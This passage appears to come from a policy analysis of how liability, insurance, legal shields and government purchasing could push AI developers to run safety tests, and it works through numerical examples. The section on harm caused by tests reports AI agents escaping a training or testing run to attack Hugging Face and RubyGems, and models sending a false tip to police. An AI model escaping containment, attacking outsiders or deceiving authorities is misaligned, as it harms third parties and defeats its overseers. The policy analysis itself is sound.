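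Suppose a model has a 1% chance of enabling a $1 billion cyberattack and a 0.1% chance of enabling a $100 billion catastrophe after which nobody collects anything. The expected harm is $10 million from the attack and $100 million from the catastrophe. A $50 million test would remove 90% of both risks, so it would prevent $99 million of expected harm. Ordinary damages cover only the attack, and the test would save the developer $9 million, so it wouldn't run it. In a simplified version of Weil's proposal, the punitive award would be

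expected harm from the catastrophe ÷ probability of the smaller harm

That is $100 million divided by 1%, or $10 billion. The developer now faces a 1% chance of paying $11 billion, and the test saves it the full $99 million.

The size of Weil's award depends on the jury's estimate of the chance of catastrophe. If the jury puts it at 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the award falls to $1 billion, and if it puts it at 1%, the award rises to $100 billion. No test yet measures such probabilities, and expert witnesses would disagree about them as widely as AI researchers do. Liability was attractive partly because it avoided the need to agree on the risk of catastrophe in advance, but under Weil's proposal the parties would have to argue about that risk in court.

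The award may also be more than the developer can pay. If the developer has $5 billion, the test saves it only $45 million and again isn't worth running. The proposal extends liability to catastrophes, but it works fully only if the developer can pay eleven times the cost of the smaller attack.

US law is another obstacle, because courts normally reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness. Weil acknowledges that the damages he proposes would have to be available without either. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards significantly more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional. The award in the example is ten times the compensation, and a smaller warning incident would require a much higher multiple. Victims would also receive far more than they had lost, which is why Weil suggests diverting part of the money to an AI safety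 fund.

A developer might also prevent the smaller incidents without preventing the catastrophe. Suppose a $5 million filter blocks 90% of the ordinary cyberattacks but does not reduce the risk of catastrophe. The developer saves $99 million in expected payments, though it has reduced the expected harm by only $9 million. It then has no reason to buy the $50 million test, because its remaining expected payments are only $11 million. A court could correct for this by raising the punitive award tenfold, but the award would then be $100 billion.

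Weil recognises the problem in his forum post *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective way of preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. That would stop courts from rewarding the filter, but it would give the developer no added reason to prevent the catastrophe. Punitive damages also give no added reason to prevent a catastrophe that happens without a smaller incident first. They are therefore most useful against dangers that cause smaller incidents first, such as increasingly serious cyberattacks.

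### How insurance could create a demand for testing

Insurance can make a company pay for a risk that exceeds its assets, because the company pays the premium every year whether or not the disaster happens. Weil now combines insurance with his other proposals. Harvard College (2026) announced a talk in which he would outline strict liability, punitive damages, and insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. Such requirements depend on testing, because someone has to measure the capabilities before anyone knows how much cover the developer must buy.

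The usual precedent is nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires American nuclear operators to carry insurance against accidents. Each operator now buys a private policy, all operators contribute if an accident costs more than the policy covers, and the law limits total liability. Each operator therefore has a financial interest in how carefully the others run their plants. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes similar arrangements for AI, arguing that clear liability and compulsory insurance can direct money towards modelling risks and designing safer systems.

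Suppose a law capped the developer's liability in the example at $9 billion and required it to insure the whole amount. An untested model adds 2% of $9 billion, or $180 million, to the insurer's expected claims. If the insurer charges that much more for an untested model, testing saves the developer $180 million in premiums and $40 million in expected losses of its own. The total saving of $220 million equals the cost of the test.

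But if the insurer charges every developer the same premium, testing saves the developer only its own $40 million, less than the $100 million it had at stake when it was uninsured and had $5 billion to lose. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when somebody else will pay. Compulsory insurance can therefore lead to less testing than liability alone if insurers don't check what developers do.

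*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists several ways for insurers to check customers' conduct: premiums based on individual risk, monitoring, safety standards as a condition of cover, and refusal to pay when the customer has broken the policy's terms. Insurers can also leave part of each loss with the customer. An AI insurer might require an independent evaluation before each release, inspect how the developer contains its test systems, and reserve the right to reject a claim if the developer had withheld a result.

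Trout examines which distortions insurance could correct in the AI industry. Developers may be judgment-proof, and competition for market share favours spending on capabilities over safety. Safety research has high initial costs, and much of its benefit goes to rivals. A bad accident would damage the whole industry's reputation, so the company that caused it would bear only part of the harm. Many developers are also young, venture-funded companies whose founders tend to be overconfident. Insurers could counter this overconfidence in a way that courts can't, because they set premiums before release and so give founders an outside estimate of the risk.

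Insurance could also help fund test methods that competitors copy. An insurer that covers all the developers can pay for a new test once and recover the cost through lower claims from every customer. This may be the best reason to have a single insurer. Trout recommends a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its customers, to cover a few major developers for catastrophic harm. He would also bar pure captives, which are insurers owned by the company they insure, because a developer that insures itself gets no outside opinion.

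He doesn't expect such an insurer to appear without a legal mandate. Insurance policies typically exclude the catastrophic risks at issue, so an ordinary policy would give a developer no reason to test for them. Weil and Arnold point out that companies have no reason to buy cover for harms they don't expect to pay for. Insurance can put the pressure of liability on a company that might otherwise escape it, but it can't replace a missing right to sue.

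Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, though he says it didn't fund the research, and his case is mostly theoretical. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), the law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff draw a more pessimistic lesson from insurance against hacking. Cyber insurers also had a financial reason to make their customers safer, and Schwarcz and Wolff argue that this doesn't guarantee AI insurers would improve safety. Trout himself cites research on other insurance markets in which insurers underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged them to tick boxes and hide information. An AI insurer that behaved this way might lower the premium for any developer that said it had "completed an evaluation", even if the evaluation was based on only three days of access.

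Frontier AI resembles cybersecurity more than nuclear power in some important respects. A reactor's design stays much the same for decades, while an insurer would have to assess several new AI models a year. Attackers also adapt to the safeguards that passed the last test. The nuclear record is itself hard to interpret, because American reactors have had both insurers and a strict federal regulator, and it is unclear how much of their safety to credit to each. Trout described his nuclear-style scheme as no substitute for regulation. Frontier AI does differ from cybersecurity in having only a few developers, so a single insurer could examine each one closely, which cyber insurers with thousands of small customers cannot do.

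### When the test itself causes the harm

The decision rule leaves out the harm that a test can do to outsiders, such as the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July 2026. Axios reported that the break-in happened during safety testing. Soham Mehta of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, said on the panel Keith covered that the agents escaped from a training run that lasted from May to July. Both accounts place the escape before the models' release. Whether it happened in testing or training matters for incentives because a developer could give up a test but not training.

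Hugging Face, the target, bore the immediate cost of repelling the attack. By Mehta's account, OpenAI identified its own agents as responsible only afterwards. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a law firm's survey of the incidents, reports that OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems. Whether OpenAI has reimbursed any of the cost does not appear to be public. The survey also covers an attack in May that forced RubyGems, a registry of software packages, to suspend new sign-ups. Independent researchers later linked that attack to OpenAI's agents, and OpenAI says it is investigating.

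Anthropic has disclosed that its models sent a false tip to the police during testing, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). The White House's new Super Intelligence Force responded by telling AI companies to report such incidents and repair any harm. This demand came from the White House, not a court, and does not settle how much a victim could collect from a developer that refused.

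Harm during an internal test is in one way simpler than harm after release, because there is no customer the developer can make pay for it. Dickinson Wright notes that one large provider's contracts now make business customers "solely responsible" for mistakes its AI makes. Such a contract can't take away the rights of an outsider who never signed it, but it can shift the final bill from the developer to the customer. Someone harmed during an internal test could base a negligence claim on the questions the panel raised about OpenAI, such as whether it had isolated the system properly and acted quickly enough once it knew.

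Liability for testing accidents raises C, the direct cost of a test. If a dangerous test has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of damage to outsiders, the developer should add $10 million to the test's cost. That is too little to change the decision in the running example, but enough to justify spending several million dollars on better containment, which the public would want. However, a test designed to bring out a model's most dangerous behaviour could be much riskier. A developer that expects to pay for every accident during testing, but only for some of the harm after release, may test less. To avoid this, courts would have to make developers pay for harm after release at least as reliably as for harm during tests.

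### The October 2026 House draft

The Trump administration prefers liability to new rules. According to Stanciuc, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, argue that existing liability law will keep developers careful. Legal experts are less confident. The main federal law against hacking requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an AI agent acts on its own. It is also unclear when the developer is responsible and when the business using the model is. Weil warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable under current law."

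On October 7, 2026, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act (CLAIM Act). It would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm done by their AI agents, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Developers would be liable even if they had taken reasonable care, which is a form of strict liability. By contrast, a Senate bill would hold them liable for hacking only if they lacked reasonable safeguards.

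In the running example, the draft would most help the victim who could show only a 40% chance that a test would have caught the defect. That victim would no longer have to prove anything about the test, so the developer could expect to pay for much more than 45% of the harm, provided it had the money. Easier lawsuits wouldn't enable a developer with $5 billion to pay in full for a defect that causes $20 billion of harm. To address that problem, the draft would need to be combined with compulsory insurance or some other guarantee of payment.

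The CLAIM Act is a discussion draft, so its terms may change before a vote. Its prospects have improved since Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in the November elections. They are now preparing legislation on AI companies' liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026), citing Reuters. They would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. His administration supports liability but may not support a bill that makes careful developers pay, since Bessent and Sacks were defending existing law.

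## Protecting developers from lawsuits if they submit to testing

A legislature can also protect developers from some lawsuits on condition that they first accept an outside evaluation. Lawyers call this a liability shield or safe harbour. In the decision rule, it counts towards R, the reward for testing. Like exclusivity, it requires no public spending. The cost falls on people the model later harms, who can't collect damages in the cases the shield covers.

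Offering legal protection in exchange for testing could also make developers less afraid of what their tests might find, because test records do much less harm to a developer that is protected from lawsuits.

### Ball's private certifiers

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) contains the most detailed version of the idea. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, objects to holding developers liable when customers misuse a model. He argues that nobody can sue the phone company because a swindler used a telephone, and that AI will be just as basic a technology. He also argues that if courts govern misuse, judges and juries with no technical expertise will write the first safety standards, and lawyers will sue whoever has the most money. His example is Manus, an agent that a Chinese start-up built on models from Alibaba and Anthropic. Anyone it harmed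 would have found Anthropic the easiest company to sue, however little Anthropic had contributed to the harm.

The telephone comparison supports only half of his proposal. Ball himself notes that many of the protected industries are among the most heavily regulated in America, so their protection came with compulsory rules. His framework has rules too, but developers could choose whether to accept them. It would work like this:

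1. A legislature sets up a commission to license private certifiers. In the federal version, heads of technical agencies sit on it beside members whom Congress and the president appoint. The commission checks that a certifier is competent and independent of the industry, but it has no general power to write rules.
2. Each certifier publishes its own safety and security standards.
3. A developer that wants protection picks a certifier, which checks that the developer meets the standards and audits it once a year.
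4. While it holds the certificate, the developer is safe from tort claims when the harm comes from somebody else's misuse of its model.
5. The certifier can withdraw the protection if the developer stops complying. The commission audits the certifiers periodically and can cancel the licence of one that has been negligent, for example by ignoring violations.

Cancelling a certifier's licence removes the protection of every developer it has certified. If two developers choose the most lenient certifier and one of them causes a major harm, the other can lose its protection too. Ball calls this a blunt instrument. He wants developers to have a reason to avoid lax certifiers.

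Many claims would remain:

| Lawsuit against a certified developer | Barred? |
|---|---|
| A customer used the model for fraud or a cyberattack | Yes |
| The same, but the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent | No |
| The model escaped while the developer was testing or using it, and harmed outsiders | No |
| The developer broke a civil rights, consumer protection or environmental statute | No |
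| Someone was hurt on the developer's premises | No |

Ball's 2025 example of a harm that certified developers could still be sued over was a model that escapes from a test and starts defrauding people on the internet. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was similar, so a certificate would probably not have protected OpenAI from a lawsuit over it. A harder case is an agent that attacks somebody while doing an innocent job for a customer. The customer has not misused the agent, and the developer is not running it. Since Ball limits the protection to misuse, the victim could apparently still sue, though the developer would no doubt argue that the customer's instructions caused the attack.

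The certificate covers a company rather than a particular model. Ball prefers this because developers change their models almost weekly, so a rule tied to one model soon goes out of date. But a developer may release several models between annual audits. Whether it must test each one before release depends on the certifier's standards, which Ball deliberately leaves open.

### OpenAI's offer

In a March 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI proposed a reward for companies that voluntarily let the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) review their models. According to Insurance Journal, these companies would be shielded from some liability, and the shield would include preemption of state rules on the security of frontier models. Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said that avoiding the state rules should be part of the incentive.

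An exemption from state rules is worth as much to a developer as complying with them would have cost. If compliance costs $5 million per model, the exemption won't persuade the developer to run a test that leaves it $180 million worse off. A state rule that cost $180 million would probably cost that much because it required extensive testing, so the exemption would remove the kind of work it was meant to encourage. Developers already submit models to CAISI without this reward, so the government might be rewarding them for something they already do. The Insurance Journal article doesn't mention any standard that a model would have to meet.

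OpenAI has since accepted outside scrutiny on other terms. By mid-2026 it publicly supported an Illinois bill that would require yearly third-party audits of large developers, according to *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the California bill that came closest to Ball's idea.

### How California's shield disappeared

State senator Jerry McNerney introduced that bill, SB 813, in 2025. Fathom, one of three organisations where Ball was a fellow, sponsored it. Fathom hoped to become a certifier itself, according to *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for the bill's first hearing.

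The original shield was broader than Ball's. It gave defendants a complete defence against claims for personal injury or property damage if a private certifier approved by the state attorney general had certified the model by the time of the injury. The only exception was intentional misconduct, so even a reckless developer was protected, as was a company that bought the certified product. In the committee's example, a company notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could sue neither the company nor the developer.

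McNerney weakened the shield after that hearing, and later versions, which appear in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), dropped it altogether:

| Version | What a certificate or audit did in court |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Defeated the claim, unless the misconduct was intentional |
| May 2025 | Made the court presume that the developer took reasonable care, unless the evidence showed otherwise |
| January 2026 | Nothing |
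| September 2026, as signed | Counted as evidence |

Plaintiffs' lawyers and industry groups both opposed the bill while its shield offered near-total immunity. The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent people who sue companies, didn't want victims to lose their rights. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology trade group, objected to vague terms such as "heightened care" and to the industry's exclusion from the certifying bodies. In January 2026, with the shield gone, TechNet complained that the bill "lacks clear incentives", according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). Since TechNet had also opposed the version with the strongest incentive, restoring the shield might not have won it over.

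Governor Newsom signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), neither protects developers from lawsuits nor creates a legal presumption in their favor. It requires a state agency to designate expert auditors (independent verification organisations) but doesn't require any developer to hire one. If someone sues over harm from an AI model, the fact that an audit took place "is relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action." Under a separate clause, the law doesn't make a developer liable merely for failing to meet one of its standards.

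The developer therefore gains evidence it can use in court. Mondaq's legal commentary *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor, though it calls the clause's exact meaning unclear. The gain is probably small, because a company could already tell a court that it had followed good safety standards, as the Consumer Attorneys pointed out in 2025. The audit can also help a victim who sues. A companion law, AB 1405, requires an audit report to list the deficiencies the auditor found and how to fix them, so the victim could show the jury a problem that the developer had not fixed.

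The law also does not reward developers for the kind of test in the running example. It defines a covered audit as a check of the internal controls and processes that a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor could confirm that a developer followed its own safety procedures without running a simulated biological attack. A developer might still want an audit to reassure customers or to prepare for a law that requires one. Mondaq reports that the agency has until May 1, 2027 to publish its criteria for the expert auditors, so no court will have to interpret the clause for some time.

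### What a shield is worth

A shield is worth no more than the liability it removes. In the running example, 5% of models have a serious defect, and the test catches 40% of those, which leaves a 3% risk after testing. Let s be the share of the $20 billion harm to others that the developer expects courts to make it pay. Without a shield, testing saves the developer, in millions of dollars,

40 + 400s

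The $40 million is its own expected loss from the defect. If a tested model earns a complete shield, testing saves the developer

40 + 1,000s

The second figure is larger because testing with a complete shield eliminates the 5% risk of paying damages, whereas testing without a shield only reduces that risk to 3%. Since the test costs $220 million, a complete shield lowers the share at which testing pays for itself from 45% to 18%.

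The shield changes the developer's decision only if courts would award between 18% and 45% of the harm. At 10%, testing would save the developer only $140 million, too little to persuade it to test. At 60%, the developer would test even without the shield, so the shield would excuse it from $360 million in expected damages without producing any more testing.

Nobody knows the value of s for frontier AI, but there are reasons to think it is low. A victim suing for negligence often can't prove what a missing test would have found. A developer that ran a reasonable test already has a good defence, so a shield mostly spares it legal fees and the risk of a jury getting the case wrong. Strict liability would make a shield more valuable, since the developer would otherwise pay for harm from defects its tests missed.

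Ball considers lawsuits a poor way to govern misuse, but developers will accept the certifiers he proposes only if they fear those lawsuits. Ball acknowledges this tension. He presents certification as a competitor to the existing system, and developers that would rather risk lawsuits can opt out.

A shield is also worth less to a developer with limited assets. Suppose the developer has only $5 billion to lose, and the defect itself would cost it $2 billion. Even under strict liability, victims could collect at most the remaining $3 billion. Testing with a shield would save the developer $190 million, which is still $30 million less than the test costs.

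All these figures assume that the developer must run the test to get the shield. Suppose a certifier requires only written safety policies, which cost almost nothing to prepare. The developer gets its certificate and no longer expects to pay for harm to others, so L falls to $2 billion and the test saves it only $40 million. If s is 60%, the developer would have run the test without a shield, because it would have saved $280 million. With the cheap certificate, it skips the test. A legislature that barred lawsuits against every developer would get the same result.

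### Care after the certificate

Protection from lawsuits can make a developer less careful, even if the developer has to earn it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee argued that once a developer had its certificate, it would have little economic reason to look for new risks or do more than the certifier required. Companies using the model would have a reason not to examine it, because a company that never learned of a danger can't have caused the harm intentionally.

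Suppose that s is 30%, so a defect would cost the developer $8 billion in all. The developer can also spend $30 million to monitor how people use the model after release, which lowers the risk of the disaster by one percentage point. Without a shield, monitoring saves the developer $80 million, so it monitors. It doesn't test, because testing would save it $160 million, which is less than the test costs. With a complete shield for tested models, the developer runs the test but stops monitoring, because monitoring now saves it only $20 million.

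The liability shield gets the test done but ends the monitoring, so the total cost of precautions and expected harm falls only from $910 million to $880 million. If monitoring were slightly more effective, the shield would leave society worse off.

Ball tries to prevent this by denying protection to developers that are grossly negligent, or fall far short of ordinary care. A developer that ignored repeated reports of criminals using its model would probably lose protection, but one that never set up a system to receive such reports might count as merely careless and keep it. The exclusion therefore deals with the worst conduct but leaves developers some reason not to look for misuse, unless the certifier requires them to.

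Revoking the certificate could be more effective. In the example, the developer gains $10 million by dropping the monitoring, while the shield is worth $180 million to it, so a 6% chance that the certifier will notice and revoke the certificate is enough to make monitoring worthwhile. But the certifier has to act before the harm occurs, or the revocation has to apply to harm already done. Under the first version of SB 813, the defence depended on whether the model had a certificate when the injury happened, so a developer caught afterwards would have kept its protection for that injury. Cancelling a certifier's licence is a less credible threat when there are few certifiers, because the commission might expose half the industry to lawsuits at once.

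Another option is to reduce the developer's liability without removing it. If a certificate cut expected damages from $6 billion to $2 billion, the developer in the example would both test and monitor. A rebuttable presumption, under which the court assumes that the developer was careful until someone shows otherwise, might have this effect. California's 2025 version was probably too weak, because a victim suing for negligence already has to show that the developer was careless, and the presumption no longer applied once the court accepted evidence of carelessness. Ball mentions a presumption as an alternative but expects that some developers would not join for so little protection.

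He also suggests limiting the shield to smaller harms, such as incidents with less than $500 million of property damage. Above that amount, the developer would get either a presumption of reasonable care or no protection. If it gets no protection above the limit, the developer still has its full incentive to prevent the $20 billion disaster, and testing for that disaster earns it relief from everyday lawsuits. When s is 30%, testing already saves the developer $160 million, so the relief has to be worth only another $60 million.

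The four rules compare as follows when s is 30%:

| Rule | Developer tests | Developer monitors | Precautions plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | No | Yes | $910 million |
| Complete shield for every developer | No | No | $1,100 million |
| Complete shield for tested models | Yes | No | $880 million |
| Shield for tested models, smaller claims only | Yes | Yes | $690 million |

The limited shield does best in the table, but the table leaves out the smaller harms themselves. Developers would take less care to prevent them, and the victims would lose at least $60 million in expected compensation for each model. Ball points out that lawsuits compensate people inefficiently, since only about half the money reaches victims. The federal programme that replaced most lawsuits over vaccine injuries pays out about 85%. A legislature could attach a similar fund to the shield, but developers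 would have no reason to test unless they paid less into the fund than they saved on lawsuits. Ball's framework doesn't include such a fund, so a small business that lost $2 million to an AI-assisted fraud could recover it only from the criminal.

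## Using government and business purchasing to favour tested models

A customer can reward testing by buying only tested models or by paying more for them. This approach leaves victims' right to sue intact, and a government agency can usually change what it asks of suppliers without a new law. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for US federal agencies, published a first draft of its contract terms for AI in March 2026 and put the final version into force on October 19. By comparison, California took about eighteen months to pass SB 813.

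One large customer's requirements can also change the product that everyone else gets. Arbel points out in *Catalytic Regulation* (2026) that Korean appliance makers and Japanese carmakers redesigned their products to qualify for US tax advantages for energy-efficient goods. Safety tests could benefit other customers in a similar way, because if one agency requires a test for biological misuse, the results also apply to the model everybody uses. The effect is weaker if the developer sells the government a separate version.

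Brundage and colleagues recommend that procurement rules require audits of frontier developers. Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama, would combine purchasing preferences with tax credits and public honours.

### Catalytic regulation

Arbel calls this mix of rewards catalytic regulation. He argues that a US government worried about competition with China is unlikely to impose strict rules on AI companies but might pay them to work on safety. That work would help regulators later, since nobody yet knows enough about making models safe to write good rules.

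A tax credit for safety research is meant to influence smaller decisions, such as which team gets the next cluster of chips. He doesn't claim that developers are short of money. By his account, OpenAI publicly promised its safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured, then gave the team 1% to 2%. He cites the tax credit in the Orphan Drug Act as a precedent, since hundreds of drugs for rare diseases won approval after it passed. But the act also gave those drugs seven years of exclusivity, so it is unclear how much the credit achieved by itself.

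A second credit would go to business customers, who might get back 10% of what they spend on a certified AI service. Suppose the developer in the running example earns its $50 million weekly margin on sales of $100 million. The credit would be worth $10 million a week, and if the developer could raise its prices by the full amount, it would collect the missing $180 million in 18 weeks. The credit would cost the government $520 million a year for this developer alone. Once rivals qualified too, competition would lower prices and customers would keep most of the credit, but an uncertified model would still be at a disadvantage.

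Arbel also proposes an "AI Safety Charter", which would give leading developers priority in federal purchasing, faster security clearances and access to government data for safety research.

Arbel considers gaming the most serious objection to research credits. Scores on many safety benchmarks rise as models become more capable, so a company could claim the credit for ordinary development. Arbel replies that developers already spend as much on capabilities as they want to, so an elaborate scheme to divert a modest subsidy would be irrational. But a company doesn't need an elaborate scheme to relabel work it was going to do anyway, which is also a problem with drug vouchers. Arbel and his co-author Mirit Eyal propose audits to prevent this.

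Public recognition would be cheaper. Arbel suggests a presidential medal for about three organisations a year, on condition that the winners publish some of their safety methods. He cites a workplace safety programme whose members get a flag to fly and have injury rates about 50% below their industries' averages. Safer workplaces are probably more likely to apply, so the programme may account for only part of the difference.

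### How customers' losses reach the developer

Business customers will pay more for a safer model if its failures cost them money, and *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* calculates how much safety this produces. In its example, several competing travel agencies use one developer's model as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses customers or pays a penalty, while the developer pays nothing directly.

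The developer first decides how much to invest in safety. Each firm then negotiates an access fee, decides how much safety work of its own to add, and chooses how much to sell. The paper measures investment by the amount of safety training data, so it covers testing only indirectly, as part of the work of making a model safer. A firm's cost for each unit it sells, before the access fee, is

a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

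Here n is the developer's investment and k is the firm's own. The cost of accidents that training can prevent starts at b and falls as investment grows, at a rate that depends on β. Training cannot reduce a. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, discounts the developer's investment because general training is less useful for a particular firm's task than the firm's own data.

Each firm has a target level of safety, kₘ, at which the last dollar it spends on training earns back just one dollar. It adds whatever the developer has not supplied:

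k = max(0, kₘ − n^ρ)

Suppose the safety target is 100 and the developer contributes 60, so the firm adds 40. If the developer's contribution rises to 80, the firm adds only 20, and the chatbot is no safer than before. The total rises only when the developer contributes more than 100.

The access fee passes only part of the incentive back to the developer. Suppose ten firms would each gain $3 million from safety work that costs the developer $20 million. If the developer can negotiate for half of each firm's gain, it would collect only $15 million, so it wouldn't do the work, even though the firms would gain a total of $30 million. The firms would be better off paying for the work jointly, but each negotiates alone. The loss is greater when the developer charges by the token (the unit of text a model processes), because firms then use the model less.

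Competition makes each firm invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's combined profits, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals. But more competitors don't always make the product safer, because each new one reduces what the others sell, which lowers their safety targets. If there are enough firms, the developer takes over the safety work, since one round of training serves all of them.

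The paper predicts how a government could change the result:

| Measure | Effect on the safety of the final product | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum safety level for firms' products | Rises if the minimum is above the firms' target | Firms may stop using the model |
| Audits that hold the developer to a minimum | Rises if the developer then does more than the firms' target | The developer may leave the market |
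| Higher fines for accidents | Rises | Lower profits and slower adoption |
| Subsidy for firms' safety work | Rises if firms do any of their own | Public cost |
| Subsidy for the developer's safety work | Rises if firms do none of their own | Public cost |

An audit of the developer can be worthwhile even if it doesn't make the final product safer, because the developer does once the work that several firms would each have paid for. In this analysis, how the law divides a given liability between the developer and its customers does not affect safety, provided they negotiate over the firm's safety work as well as the price. A developer that bears more of the liability charges more for access, so contracts that make business customers "solely responsible" for an AI's mistakes would affect the model's price but not its safety.

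These theoretical predictions assume that auditors enforce every rule perfectly. The paper also leaves out catastrophic risks and covers only less serious errors that more training data predictably reduces.

### Harm to customers and harm to everyone else

Arbel's main example of a company that profited from safety is Volvo, which made the three-point seat belt standard in 1959 and let competitors copy it. Seat belts protect the buyer and passengers, yet Ford gained no advantage over Chevrolet when it offered them for $9 in 1956. Tests for biological misuse should be harder to sell because they mostly protect people other than the buyer.

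In the running example, the test has a 2% chance of preventing $20 billion of harm to people other than the developer. If the developer can charge customers half of what they expect to save, it can earn the missing $180 million only if they expect to save $360 million. For that, $18 billion of the harm, or 90%, would have to fall on customers. They could plausibly bear that share of the harm from a chatbot that gives bad advice, but not from a cyberattack on hospitals that never bought the model.

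Unlike a private customer, a government is also responsible for citizens who never use the model, so it can demand a test for biological misuse even if no agency would ever ask the model about pathogens. Public purchasing could reward developers for running tests that private customers have no reason to pay for, if agencies ask for them.

### What the GSA asks for

In August 2025 the GSA added Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT to the list of products that agencies can easily buy. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use*, a senior official said the agency was focused on models that prioritise truthfulness, accuracy, transparency and freedom from ideological bias. None of these criteria concerns dangerous capabilities.

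The clause that took effect in October 2026 is mainly about protecting government data. It applies when an agency buys a product with a language model as a material feature, and government data goes into or comes out of the model. Contractors may not train models on that data without permission and must give the agency reasonable means of human oversight, according to MeriTalk. They must also report certain events. The deadlines below come from The Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) and Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026).

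| Event | When the contractor must tell the agency |
|---|---|
| It adds or replaces a language model | 30 days in advance |
| A change materially weakens safeguards, increases bias or worsens performance | Within 7 days |
| It learns of a material violation of the clause | Within 72 hours |
| It discovers a security incident that may affect government data | Within 72 hours, then daily updates |

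The government reserves the right to run automated assessments of a model for "bias, truthfulness, safety" and anything else it chooses. It can also suspend use of the model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the contractor had dealt with performance problems.

The clause does not appear to require any evaluation before a model's release. Will and MeriTalk mention no such requirement, and neither does *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, a summary by the law firm Wiley. An agency could use the 30 days' notice to test a new model before its own staff get it. Thirty days is longer than any outside evaluation in the first section's table, but the public may have been using the model for months by then. The right to suspend gives developers some reason to test safety in advance, but a developer whose model failed the government's assessment would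 lose only federal sales.

The GSA issued the clause as a deviation from its existing regulations, which let it act before completing a formal rulemaking. It could add a testing requirement the same way and withdraw it just as quickly. Because the next administration might cancel the requirement with a memo, a developer would give less weight to the reward for testing when deciding whether to hire a permanent testing team.

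The first draft of the GSA's proposed AI contract clause would have used purchasing power against developers' own restrictions by forbidding contractors to refuse a task because of company policy, according to Mondaq's *AI For Government* (2026). It would also have given the government a licence for "any lawful Government purpose", which the GSA dropped in June, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). When the draft appeared, the Pentagon was already in a dispute with Anthropic over whether developers could restrict how the government used their models.

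### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company's terms barred customers from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and the company refused. He declared Claude a supply chain risk on March 3, and on March 6 the department ordered its removal within 180 days. These dates come from the appeals court's opinion, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The designation also restricts defence contractors' use of Claude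 in Pentagon work.

The Pentagon says it can't rely on a supplier that limits what the military does with its product. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Emil Michael, the department's head of research and engineering, said on television in November that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development. Those limits are broader than the two prohibitions the court described. In court, the government showed that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would violate its terms. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government argued that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during a mission.

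Anthropic says its supply-chain risk designation uses a law Congress wrote for hostile foreign actors to punish it for its public statements about AI safety. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a brief by seventeen former national security officials supporting Anthropic's appeal. The officials note that Hegseth announced the designation four days before his formal finding, and they argue that no company can keep its safety commitments "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation."

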